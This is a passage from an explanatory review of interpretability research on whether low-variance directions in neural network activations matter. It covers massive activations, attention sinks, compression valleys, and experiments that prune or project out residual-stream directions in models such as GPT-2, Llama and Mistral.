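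Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to training, because a network gets more training on common features and learns them earlier. But part of the gap would exist even if the network represented both features equally strongly. A feature that moves the activation by a fixed length has a variance proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of examples that contain it. This is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%, so the rare feature would have 64% less variance.

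### Exceptions to the pattern

The same researchers trained transformers on strings of letters, strings of nested brackets and artificial English sentences. Just before the output, simpler features usually explained more variance, as in the small networks. So did features that the transformer had to report earlier in its answer and features with more possible values. For example, the identity of the subject noun explained far more variance than whether it was plural. Earlier in the network, simpler features did not always explain more variance. For nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the half of the transformer that reads the input, even though it is not a simple feature.

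The most striking exception came from image classifiers trained to report an object's color, texture and shape. Convolutional networks without residual connections favored color, which can be read from a single pixel. ResNets, which add each layer's output to a running sum much as a transformer does, strongly favored shape, even though it was the slowest feature for them to learn and color was the fastest. In another test, the images contained three objects and some questions were about whether two of them matched. Both kinds of network then favored color and texture over shape at the last layer with spatial information, but nearly all the differences were gone by the penultimate layer.

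Training settings can also matter. In the small networks, combining the Adam optimizer with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, produced a slight preference for the hard feature once training had fully converged. The usual pattern held in transformers trained with dropout.

Difficulty is therefore not a reliable guide to variance. Even in the exceptions, variance doesn't indicate importance, since the ResNets needed shape no more than color. The exceptions also don't show that small-variance directions tend to be the important ones, because the task gave every feature an equal role by design. In ordinary training, the easy features' larger share of the variance may well reflect greater importance. Lampinen and colleagues mention research on ResNets trained on real photographs, in which simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, though complex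 ones still contributed.

### Comparing networks and brains

Unequal variance also distorts comparisons between systems. Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists use to compare artificial networks with brains, measures the distance between a system's activations for every pair of inputs. It then correlates these distances with those from another system. When Lampinen and colleagues applied it to their small networks, a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Two networks trained on the same hard features could even look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features.

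Lampinen and colleagues (2025) argue that brain research may have the same problem. Artificial networks with quite different designs predict brain recordings about equally well, and one possible reason is that all of them, and perhaps the brain too, mostly represent the simplest features. Researchers also often judge a model's predictions against how well one person's recordings predict another's. They call this benchmark a noise ceiling because they treat whatever can't be predicted from the other person's recordings as noise. But if two brains compute the same complex feature in incompatible ways, some of that "noise" is an important part of the computation. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which a field studies the signals that are easiest to detect and neglects the others.

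Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data, as an extreme case. A server performs a calculation on encrypted numbers without ever decrypting them and returns an encrypted result. Decrypting the data at any intermediate step would give the corresponding step of the ordinary calculation, but without the key the data look meaningless by design. A system can therefore compute in an orderly way without holding any of its information in a form that PCA or a linear probe could recover. The example shows only that this is possible, and they don't suggest that brains or language models encrypt their activations. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they think the need for efficiency may push learned systems towards simpler formats.

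Lampinen and colleagues also reject treating every direction as equally important, because that would make the features hard to distinguish from noise. In the 64-unit layer, the two outputs together depend on only two directions, so the other 62 dimensions cannot affect the answers. Interventions help, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with PCA, regression or clustering, which favor high-variance features. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of another. Lampinen and colleagues recommend first describing the system's behavior thoroughly, then looking for the part that the known features don't explain.

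### Evidence from language models

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) draws on the 2024 experiments to explain why language models sometimes fail to recall in one language a fact they learned in another. It proposes that when a text's language is easy to recognize and useful for predicting the answer, it dominates the model's representations, which then separate by language instead of sharing facts across languages.

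*Compression Hacking* (2025) concludes instead that the leading principal components contain the core semantic information and that noise dominates the small ones. In the models it examines, variance falls exponentially over the leading components and then levels out into a long tail of small, nearly equal values. Noise would produce a flat tail, but so could thousands of rare features that each contribute about 0.01 of variance. Telling these apart requires measuring what the model does with the directions in the tail.

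One such measurement suggests that the large components matter more. *From Stories to Features* (2026) examines how feed-forward blocks change the residual stream along roughly 1,000 directions per block. In the middle of the network, the blocks shrank the stream's content more along low-variance directions than along high-variance ones. Content along directions that represented concepts shrank less than content along random directions, but no less than content along principal components with similar variance. If small-variance content fades as it passes through the network, the output may be less sensitive to it, which would partly reinforce the effect of its low variance instead of offsetting it. Still, a block can use information and erase it in the same step, so content that fades early may already have influenced the output.

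*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) defines a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity, and estimates the sensitivities in GPT-2 by adding a little noise along each principal component. Averaged over tokens, they were about equal across all 768 directions. Salfati infers that importance is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard. But if the sensitivities were equal, importance would be exactly as concentrated as variance, and dropping the smallest components would be the best choice. That is hard to reconcile with Salfati's finding that keeping about 95% of the variance raised GPT-2's perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Either the sensitivities differ more than the averages suggest, or dropping the components changed the activations too much for a formula that assumes small changes.

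Shafran and Geva offer a possible explanation for how sensitivities can be unequal in each context but equal on average. They found that sensitivity within a single context was highly concentrated, with a median participation ratio between 23 and 47 in their four models, or around 1% of the residual stream's width. But the sensitive directions changed from one context to the next, so averaging over many contexts would make the sensitivities look much more even than they are in any one of them.

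They also compared directions that researchers commonly use to represent concepts. A step along the difference between average activations with and without a concept changed the output about 90% more than a step of the same size in a random direction. For directions found by linear probes, the change was 38% larger than for random ones. *From Stories to Features* reports that activations also vary more along difference-of-averages directions than along random ones, so high variance and high sensitivity can go together in language models. But the direction that best promoted a given concept in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment with the concept in another context, and less than 10% in early layers. A fixed list of important directions, whether ranked by variance or by average sensitivity, will therefore leave out some that the model depends on in particular contexts.

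## The view that a few extreme activations create the appearance of low dimension

Variance is an average of squared distances from the mean, so one activation very far from the rest can contribute more to it than thousands of ordinary ones. Trained transformers produce such activations. A middle layer can therefore have a participation ratio near 1 even if nearly all of its activations spread over many directions.

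### Rogue dimensions

Researchers first ran into this problem with cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. By this measure, the activations for almost any two words in GPT-2's final layer looked nearly identical, as if they all lay in a narrow cone. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the similarity into the contributions of individual coordinates in four language models. Between one and five coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, dominated it. In the two layers before XLNet's last, a single coordinate supplied about 99% of the average similarity between random tokens.

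The values of the rogue dimensions depended heavily on whether a token came first in the text or was a full stop. When Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the similarities agreed better with human judgments of word meaning in almost every layer. Setting the rogue dimensions to zero in the final layer barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet.

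A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity because it is large for every token or because it varies a lot. PCA subtracts the mean, which removes an offset that all tokens share but not one that only a few tokens have.

### How massive activations arise

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced the most extreme values to particular tokens. A "massive activation" is an extreme value in a single coordinate of one token's vector. For a short sentence, a middle layer of Llama 2 7B has about 40,000 coordinate values. At most four are massive, and the largest is around 2,600, compared with a median magnitude of 0.2. The massive values always occur in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, only the first token has them. Mixtral also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

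The values appear suddenly, after one or two early blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how a feed-forward block in Llama 2 7B produces them. The block multiplies pairs of weighted sums of its input h, and for the few coordinates that spike, the result is approximately

output ≈ λ (s·h)²

where s is a fixed direction of length 1 and λ is a large constant. Normalization has already scaled h to length √d, so (s·h)² equals d times the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With d = 4,096, this averages 1 for inputs pointing in random directions and reaches 4,096 for an input exactly along s. Only a token whose vector happens to line up with s triggers the spike.

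The spiking coordinates share almost the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. The outlier therefore lies along one direction in the residual stream. Later blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates, so the spike persists. One or a few blocks near the end of the network then cancel it by adding values of the opposite sign.

### How they serve attention sinks

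The weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens must sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to retrieve. An attention sink is a token that receives this weight. In Llama 2 7B, most attention goes to the tokens with spikes, starting in the layer after the spikes appear.

Normalization connects the spikes to the sinks. Before each block, the model divides a token's vector by its length and multiplies by √d, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B. The two massive values in that model average about 2,557 and −1,507, giving a length of roughly 2,970. After normalization they become 55 and −32, while a coordinate of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. The attention heads therefore receive almost the same vector whatever word the token was. They can learn to give that vector a high score, and they retrieve nearly the same information from it each time. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sinks add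 almost the same vector to the attention output at every position, like a fixed bias term.

Sinks can occur without spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed the spikes by changing how the model normalizes its activations, and the sinks remained. They report that either the spikes or the sinks can be removed without making the model worse at predicting text. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned bias in each attention head. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations.

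### One extreme token among 1,000

Suppose 1,000 tokens have activations in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 along every direction. Every measure of effective dimension that avoids a threshold gives 100. A typical vector, measured from the mean, has length 10. Now move one token a distance of 1,000 along one direction. As with the rare features described earlier, moving a fraction q of the tokens by a distance D adds a variance of

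q(1 − q)D² = 0.001 × 0.999 × 1,000² = 999

That direction's variance rises from 1 to 1,000, out of a total of 1,099. The first principal component then accounts for 91% of the variance, although the activations of 999 of the 1,000 tokens are unchanged.

| Measure | Without the extreme token | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in PC1 | 1% | 91% |
| Components for 90% of variance | 90 | 1 |
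| Components for 99% of variance | 99 | 90 |
| Stable rank | 100 | 1.10 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 1.21 |
| Effective rank (Roy and Vetterli) | 100 | 57 |

If a fraction q of tokens is extreme, those tokens account for half the variance once their distance from the others is about 1/√q times the typical length of the others. That is 32 times if one token in 1,000 is extreme, but only about nine times if one in 77 is, which is roughly how often a first token occurs in the short passages that Delisle and Tan used.

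### Compression valleys

In the middle layers of many language models, the entropy of the activations' squared singular values drops sharply and later recovers. Researchers call this a compression valley, and some have interpreted it as the model discarding redundant information. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to massive activations at the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker that many models place before the text.

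Their proof concerns one prompt and doesn't subtract the mean. Let M be the squared length of the BOS vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value is the most squared length that any single direction can capture. The direction of the BOS vector captures all of M, plus some fraction α of R, so

share of the largest component ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

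For a 100-token prompt in which the BOS vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 10, M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900. Even if α is zero, one direction must hold at least 99% of the total squared length. Only the ratio of lengths matters, and Gemma 7B reaches a similar imbalance by shrinking the other tokens' vectors, because its BOS vector is already long at the start.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first feed-forward block adds to the BOS token. On their scale, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their spikes in several stages, so the researchers had to delete every stage to remove the whole entropy valley. In some models, the attention sinks remained after the valley was gone.

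Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still regard the valley as useful compression, partly because linear probes do best in the middle of the network. Their own theorem weakens this interpretation, because it bounds the entropy using the length of one token's vector and is compatible with any arrangement of the others. Delisle and Tan also trained probes on middle-layer activations from eight models, for four tasks such as judging a review's sentiment. Deleting PC1 changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. PC1 alone gave 38 to 40%, compared with about 35% for random guessing. The direction that produces the low entropy therefore isn't what makes middle layers good for classification.

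### PC1's share by layer and position

Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean before measuring variance, and PC1 still dominated. Its share of middle-layer variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and was between 93% and 97% in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and three Pythia models.

In Pythia-160M, PC1 held 5% of the variance at the embedding, 21% after layer 1 (counting from 0), 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layers 3 and 4. Its share fell to 45% at layer 10, then rose to 64% at the last layer. In three untrained copies of the model, it stayed between about 4% and 5% at every layer, so training creates PC1's large share.

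The final normalization then cut PC1's share of the variance from 64% to 6%. This step mainly evens out the vectors' lengths, which suggests that PC1 dominated mostly because a few vectors were much longer than the rest. Every attention and feed-forward block also normalizes its input, so PCA on the raw residual stream weights tokens very differently than those blocks do.

Delisle and Tan also repeated the PCA without certain tokens, on passages of up to 128 tokens:

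| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS token added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

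GPT-2 and Llama fit the simplest version of the view, in which one position per passage accounts for nearly all of the effect. But leaving out the first position does not always remove the effect. Without a BOS token, Llama's dominant direction remains after the first position is left out, so other tokens must also vary strongly along it. Gemma's dominant direction almost vanishes when there is no BOS token. Pythia and Qwen-2.5-7B keep theirs with or without one.

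The most likely explanation for Qwen-2.5-7B is that its extreme tokens also occur later in the text, as they do in Mixtral. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes additional sinks in some models that differ from the one at the BOS token, but this doesn't establish that they are the cause here. Better evidence comes from a related model, Qwen3-8B, where Delisle and Tan selected tokens by vector length instead of position. Leaving out the longest 0.8% cut PC1's share at an early layer from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same proportion of tokens, so the extreme tokens formed a clearly separate group.

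PC1's share of the variance also depends on passage length. If each passage has about the same number of extreme tokens, those tokens are rarer in longer passages. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 88% with passages of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. The ratio of PC1's variance to all the rest fell from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.5, roughly a factor of four each time the passages became four times as long, as the formula q(1 − q)D² predicts. Two researchers could therefore get different dimensions for the same layer of the same model because they cut the text into different lengths.

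DINOv2, an image model that divides a picture into patches and treats them as tokens, allows a direct test of this view. At one layer, PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance among patches. Delisle and Tan redirected the outputs of 50 feed-forward neurons to an added token that doesn't correspond to any patch, and PC1's share fell to 4% without retraining.

### Two results for the same Llama model

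In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan report that one direction accounts for 97% of the variance, while Wang and colleagues report an effective rank equal to 88% of the width. Both figures are correct, for two reasons.

Wang and colleagues excluded outliers. Delisle and Tan kept all tokens and got 97%, but their figure drops to 2.9% without the first position. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count a small group of tokens.

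The choice of formula accounts for some of the difference between estimates of effective dimension. Suppose outliers put 97% of the variance in PC1, and the other 4,095 of 4,096 directions share the remainder equally. PC1's standard deviation is then 364 times that of any other direction, but only 8% of the sum of the standard deviations. Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, which uses standard deviations, is about 2,760, or 67% of the width, while the participation ratio, which uses variances, is 1.06.

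The variance that remains after removing the outliers may still be unevenly spread. If PC1 holds 2.9% of it, the stable rank is about 35, and the participation ratio could be anywhere from 35 to about 960. Massive activations can explain why Gupta and Shenk found participation ratios near 1 in middle layers, but not why attention outputs have a lower effective rank than the residual stream, since Wang and colleagues excluded outliers from both.

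### The dominant direction has a function

Deleting PC1 harms the model, although calling it an artifact suggests that it wouldn't. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's position along PC1 with the overall average at the middle layer, perplexity rose from about 13 to 100 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 13 to over 4,600 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Doing the same to a random direction had almost no effect. An SAE that ignored PC1 would therefore damage the model, and the correction they propose for SAEs adds PC1 back before the next layer.

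The damage can be worse earlier in the network. Removing the PC1 part of one early feed-forward block's output raised Llama's perplexity to about 55,000. Restoring the original values along PC1 at the middle layer hardly helped, which suggests that the layers in between were already producing faulty outputs without their sinks. The equivalent edit in GPT-2 did no harm.

This also helps explain why Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions hardly affect predictions. They altered these dimensions at the final layer, where no attention blocks remain to use a sink.

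This direction mostly supplies the model with a constant. In Llama 2 13B, Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero where they first appear, and perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. When they used the average values instead, perplexity stayed at 4.88. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the average for its position in the passage, which did no measurable damage. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same replacement still raised perplexity to about 85, as one would expect if the positions of the extreme tokens vary from text to text.

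Researchers can therefore measure the dimension of ordinary tokens by leaving out the extreme tokens and rerunning PCA. But to describe how the model works, they have to keep the extreme values, or at least a constant in the right places, because every later attention block may depend on them.

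## What happens to a model when small-variance directions are removed

The most direct way to test whether a model depends on its small-variance directions is to remove them and measure how much worse it predicts text. The results vary widely. In one experiment, removing components that held about 0.1% of the variance tripled GPT-2's perplexity. In another, removing 30% of the directions at every layer of a 66-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity by less than 6%.

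### How the test works

Researchers first run the model on a calibration sample to get the mean activation μ and the top k principal components at a layer. Writing V for the matrix whose columns are those components, they replace each activation x with

x′ = μ + VVᵀ(x − μ)

Researchers keep each token's position along the top k components and give all tokens the same position along the others. They then run the later layers on the modified activations, x′, and compare the loss with the intact model's.

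Researchers who test this differ in how many layers they remove directions from, whether they adjust the rest of the model afterwards, and whether they set the position along a removed direction to its mean or to zero. Suppose every token's position along some direction is close to the mean of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Setting it to 5 moves a typical token by about 0.1, while setting it to zero moves every token by about 5, and later layers may rely on that constant.

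### Cutting GPT-2 to 256 directions or fewer

Salfati ran the test on GPT-2's residual stream at blocks 3 to 8, using a small calibration sample of 32 passages of 256 tokens each (8,192 tokens in total). Salfati works for fraQtl AI Research, a compression company, and has written a companion study in favor of quantization, which stores every direction less precisely instead of deleting some. The result therefore suits the company's approach, though that doesn't make it wrong.

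| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (intact) | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |

Salfati's conclusion that importance is spread broadly doesn't follow from the loss being equally sensitive to all directions. Equal sensitivity would make the loss rise in proportion to the variance removed, so removing 5%, 1% and 0.1% of the variance would raise it in the ratio 50 to 10 to 1. The actual ratio is about 3.8 to 2.1 to 1.

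The formula for small changes, in which the loss grows in proportion to the cut, clearly fails somewhere between the mildest and most severe cuts. Scaling up from the mildest cut predicts that the most severe one would raise the loss by 56 nats, but guessing uniformly among all 50,257 tokens gives a total loss of only 10.8 nats. The table therefore doesn't show whether GPT-2 is equally sensitive along all components, much more sensitive along the smallest ones, or neither.

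### Possible reasons for the damage

Several features of the setup could have made the damage worse. Salfati did not test them separately, so their effects can only be inferred from other measurements.

Salfati found that two directions held 90% of the variance after block 3. Delisle and Tan's measurements suggest that this is mostly due to extreme activations on the first token of each passage. If so, ordinary tokens account for only about 10% of the variance. Keeping 95% of the total would then keep only half of the variation among ordinary tokens, while keeping 99% would keep nine-tenths of it. The most severe cut, which kept 95%, was therefore probably much harsher than it appears. This doesn't explain all of the damage, because even the mildest cut, which would have removed about 1% of the ordinary variation, tripled perplexity.

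Normalization can introduce errors in the directions that the projection kept. If a projection shortens a token's vector, normalization scales up what remains. Removing half of the squared length makes the remaining part about 41% too large (a factor of √2). A block could then give the wrong output even if it used none of the deleted directions.

Salfati also projected the stream at six blocks. Each projection removes anything the preceding blocks wrote outside the retained subspace, so later blocks receive distorted inputs. Similar errors built up when Salfati replaced whole blocks with linear approximations. Replacing five in sequence raised perplexity by 151, and the approximations fitted later blocks less well because the inputs to those blocks had changed.

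### Variance and prediction in Mistral 7B

Salfati also compared two rankings of directions in the middle of Mistral 7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. One ranked them by variance. The other used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions at one layer that correlate most strongly with directions at another, in this case the last block. The top 128 directions in each ranking overlapped by only 4%. The CCA directions predicted the last block's output better, with a 23% higher R² (the fraction of variation explained).

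Two random 128-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 128/4,096, or about 3%, so ranking by variance was barely better than chance at finding the CCA directions. But CCA effectively gives every direction the same variance before comparing them, which removes any advantage for high-variance directions. CCA also doesn't show that the model uses the directions it finds, because a direction that later blocks neither read nor overwrite would correlate almost perfectly with itself at the end of the network.

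The sample size is also a problem, because with 8,192 tokens and 4,096 coordinates at each layer, CCA can find nearly perfect correlations even between unrelated datasets. Salfati added a regularization term, which reduces this risk but may not eliminate it.

### A single cut in Llama 3.1 8B

Wang and colleagues tested a single layer, which avoids the errors that build up from repeated projection. They still needed 96.9% of the residual stream's directions to recover 99% of the loss, so they could remove only about 127 of the 4,096 directions.

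That 1% is a share of the gap between the intact model's loss and its loss when zeros replace the activations. For an attention block's output, the gap is probably small, because the rest of the residual stream remains. Zeroing the stream itself erases everything the first half of the network computed. If this raised the loss by 8 nats, 1% would be 0.08 nats, or about an 8% rise in perplexity. The 1% therefore probably allowed a much larger absolute increase in loss for the residual stream than for the attention outputs, yet the stream still needed far more directions.

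Attention sinks may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues left out extreme tokens when they computed the components. If they later projected those tokens too, the direction of the massive activations could have ranked low, and removing it would have disabled the sinks. In Delisle and Tan's test on the same model, removing PC1 raised the loss by about 2 nats. If the gap were 8 nats, this one direction would account for a quarter of it, and recovery could not reach 99% without it.

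### How many directions one text needs

These tests use one set of components for many texts. In a forum post, *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) instead looked for the directions that Llama 3 8B needs for a single text. The experiment projected what each layer adds to the stream, rather than the stream itself, onto components computed from the same text. A binary search then found how many components the model needed to give that text its original probability.

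Of the four texts, a reflection on the meaning of life needed 1,886 directions, some English–French translations 2,518, a congratulatory email 2,696 and an explanation of relativity 3,329. These figures are only approximate, because the author acknowledged a bug that left the feed-forward blocks out when computing the components. They also depend on the length of the text. One short text yielded only 2,272 vectors, which cannot span more than that many directions, however many the model might use elsewhere.

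Restoring a text's probability also doesn't restore the model's normal behavior. Limited to 1,886 directions, the model began its continuation of the meaning-of-life prompt with "to find happy. We is the meaning of life."

tailcalled then checked whether different texts needed the same directions. Two random subspaces with n₁ and n₂ dimensions should overlap by about n₁n₂/4,096, which is 1,159 for subspaces of 1,886 and 2,518. The measured overlaps matched this formula to within about 1%, as if each text used a random set of directions. But this doesn't rule out a small set that every text needs. If those two subspaces shared 50 directions and were otherwise random, their overlap would be about 1,170, which is still within 1%.

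In a larger run, about half of the 1,291 texts used even the least-used direction. tailcalled took this as evidence that the model has no directions reserved for particular subjects. However, the model had generated these texts without a prompt, and most were math problems, so the sample covered few subjects. tailcalled described the work as a null result and noted that other choices, such as ranking directions by their effect on probabilities, might change it.

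### Compressing models by deleting directions

Engineers also delete directions to make models smaller and faster, and their results are the main evidence that models can work without many of them. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method. It rotates the residual stream so that each coordinate corresponds to a principal component, and adjusts the weights to keep the model's output the same. It then deletes the coordinates with the least variance, along with the rows and columns of the weight matrices that read or write them.

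SliceGPT's method is gentler than the projection in Salfati's experiment. It computes the components after normalization, when all tokens have vectors of the same length, so a token with a massive activation has no extra influence on them. It also doesn't subtract the mean, so directions with a large constant offset rank high and survive. Each block has its own components, and an added matrix converts between one block's components and the next's. SliceGPT computes them one block at a time, using activations from the model with its earlier blocks already cut, so each set fits the inputs its block will receive.

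Removing 30% of the directions without retraining raised the perplexity of OPT 66B, an older Meta model, from 9.33 to 9.85. Llama 2's perplexity rose more, from 5.47 to 8.12 in the 7B version and from 3.32 to 5.05 in the 70B version. Ashkboos and colleagues attribute the larger increase to Llama 2's variance being spread more evenly across directions, which leaves fewer that are safe to remove.

Some more recent models are less tolerant still. Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *IrekoGPT*, report these perplexities for SliceGPT, using a smaller calibration sample:

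| Model | Intact | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 5.93 | 6.82 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.24 | 8.05 | 11.29 | 19.41 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.75 | 12.69 | 16.36 | 23.31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.71 | 18.51 | 20.42 | 23.39 |

Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 4,096 directions, but removing 30% of them multiplied perplexity by 1.6 in Llama 2 and by 3.1 in Llama 3.1. The effect of removing directions therefore depends on more than a model's width.

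These results conflict less with Salfati's than they seem to, because Salfati made much larger cuts. Even the smallest cut removed two-thirds of GPT-2's directions and multiplied perplexity by 3.1. When SliceGPT removed half of Llama 2 7B's directions, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 17.17, also a factor of 3.1.

The compression results support ranking directions by variance over some simpler methods. When Ashkboos and colleagues deleted the matrix columns with the smallest norms instead of the small-variance directions, perplexity rose into the thousands after a few deletions. In *RCPU*, Haruta, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) also favor keeping large-variance dimensions when pruning, because errors are harder to repair without them.

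Variance is less reliable for deciding how much to cut from each layer. Ashkboos and colleagues tried removing the same share of variance from every layer instead of the same number of directions, while keeping the total cut close to 25%. This slightly improved the OPT models but made Llama 2 worse, raising the 7B version's perplexity from 6.84 to 7.63.

### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

Removing directions can harm a model by deleting information and by giving later layers inputs unlike those they received in training. Moriello and colleagues provide a way to estimate the second effect. To make a single model that could run at several widths, they computed all the components from the uncut model and deleted directions only when running it. With 35% of the directions removed, this version of Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 57.19, compared with 27.02 for SliceGPT, which removed just as many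 directions but recomputed the components after each cut.

Moriello and colleagues computed the components from activations at several widths. They also adjusted the matrices that determine what attention heads copy from each token, so that the matrices' outputs on inputs with directions removed were closer to their outputs in the intact model. With 30% of its directions removed, Llama 3.2 1B reached a perplexity of 20.41, compared with 23.31 for SliceGPT. Some of SliceGPT's damage could therefore be repaired without restoring the deleted directions. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, also adjusting the matrices gave slightly worse results than changing only how the components were computed.

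Another way to limit the disturbance is to leave the residual stream alone and compress the inside of each attention and feed-forward block. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IntraSlice*, argue that a cut to the stream affects every later layer because residual connections carry the error forward. In their tests on Llama 2 7B at 30% compression, perplexity was 7.11 with cuts inside the blocks and 8.64 with SliceGPT. The location of the cuts may not explain the whole difference, because their method also sets how much to remove from each block. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that the output of one block can have a lower dimension than the stream it joins.

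### Choosing directions by their effect on the output

If variance were a perfect guide to importance, no other ranking could choose better directions to delete. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, tested this by keeping SliceGPT's procedure but also taking sensitivity into account. They combined two matrices at each layer:

M = τC + H/τ

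C contains the average squares and products of the activations' coordinates, and H describes how sensitive the output is to changes in different directions, averaged over tokens. In M, a large τ gives more weight to the size of the activations, and a small τ gives more weight to sensitivity. The researchers deleted the directions with the smallest eigenvalues of M. They tried five values of τ at each layer and kept the one with the lowest estimated damage.

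Removing 30% of the directions from Llama 3.2 3B raised its perplexity from 11.76 to 57.17 with SliceGPT's variance-based choice of directions, and to 30.14 with an alternative choice. The alternative reduced the rise in loss by 40%. In Mistral 7B, it reduced the average KL divergence from the intact model by only 6%, from 0.975 to 0.914. Variance was therefore a much better guide to which directions to remove in Mistral 7B than in Llama 3.2 3B.

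Thrash and colleagues also changed activations in Llama 3.2 3B by a fixed amount along different directions. Changes along directions with higher sensitivity according to H generally affected the output more. This is evidence that sensitivity differs between directions, at least in that model. However, H is an average, so it can underestimate the importance of a direction that matters only in certain contexts.

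Even the better choice of directions more than doubled perplexity when 30% were removed. Removing 10% lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 76.6% to 66.0% with SliceGPT and to 69.7% with the sensitivity-based method. The directions with the least variance evidently included some that the model needed for math.

### What removal tests cannot show

If removing a direction harms a model, later layers depend on that direction in some way, but it may not carry information about the text. In the Llama 3 8B experiment, for example, limiting the model to an intermediate number of directions made its layers write much larger vectors than usual. The vectors shrank again when the model kept more directions, so the missing directions may normally limit the size of these vectors.

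Removing many directions at once also doesn't show which ones mattered. A 30% cut to a 4,096-dimensional stream deletes 1,229 directions, and the damage could come from a few of them or from small contributions by all of them. Removing directions one at a time can miss some that matter, because if two directions carry the same information, the model may do fine without one of them but fail without both.

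A harmless removal also doesn't prove that a direction was unused. Average perplexity can hide a large effect on a few rare tokens. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) adds that perplexity and benchmark scores measure only the part of a computation that affects the output, so the model could use a direction internally even if removing it barely changes either measure.

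Retraining makes the results even harder to interpret. After removing 30% of Llama 2 70B's directions, Ashkboos and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model, and its average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks recovered to 74.3%, compared with 76.6% for the original. A narrower model can therefore do these tasks almost as well, but the original may still have used the removed directions, since fine-tuning may have taught the smaller model to do the tasks in a different way.

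## Whether small-variance directions are used or only readable

Removal tests show that a model depends on some of its small-variance directions, but they don't show what information those directions hold. To find out, researchers usually start from a property, such as whether a statement is true, and look for a direction that represents it. They may find that a probe can read the property from the direction, that changing the activation along the direction changes the output, or that the model relies on the direction when it processes ordinary text. The third finding implies the second, but otherwise none of these findings guarantees another.

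A very small network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, makes the difference clear. It takes a number x, copies it into two of three hidden units and leaves the other at zero, so the hidden activation is (x, 0, x). The output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

A probe can read x perfectly from h₁, but the output doesn't depend on h₁. Adding 1 to h₂ raises the output by 2, more than the same change to h₃ would, but h₂ is zero for every input. The network relies only on h₃, the one unit that both varies across inputs and affects the output. Variance alone cannot identify h₃, because h₁ varies just as much, and ranking units by sensitivity alone would put h₂ first.

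### How much variance truth directions hold

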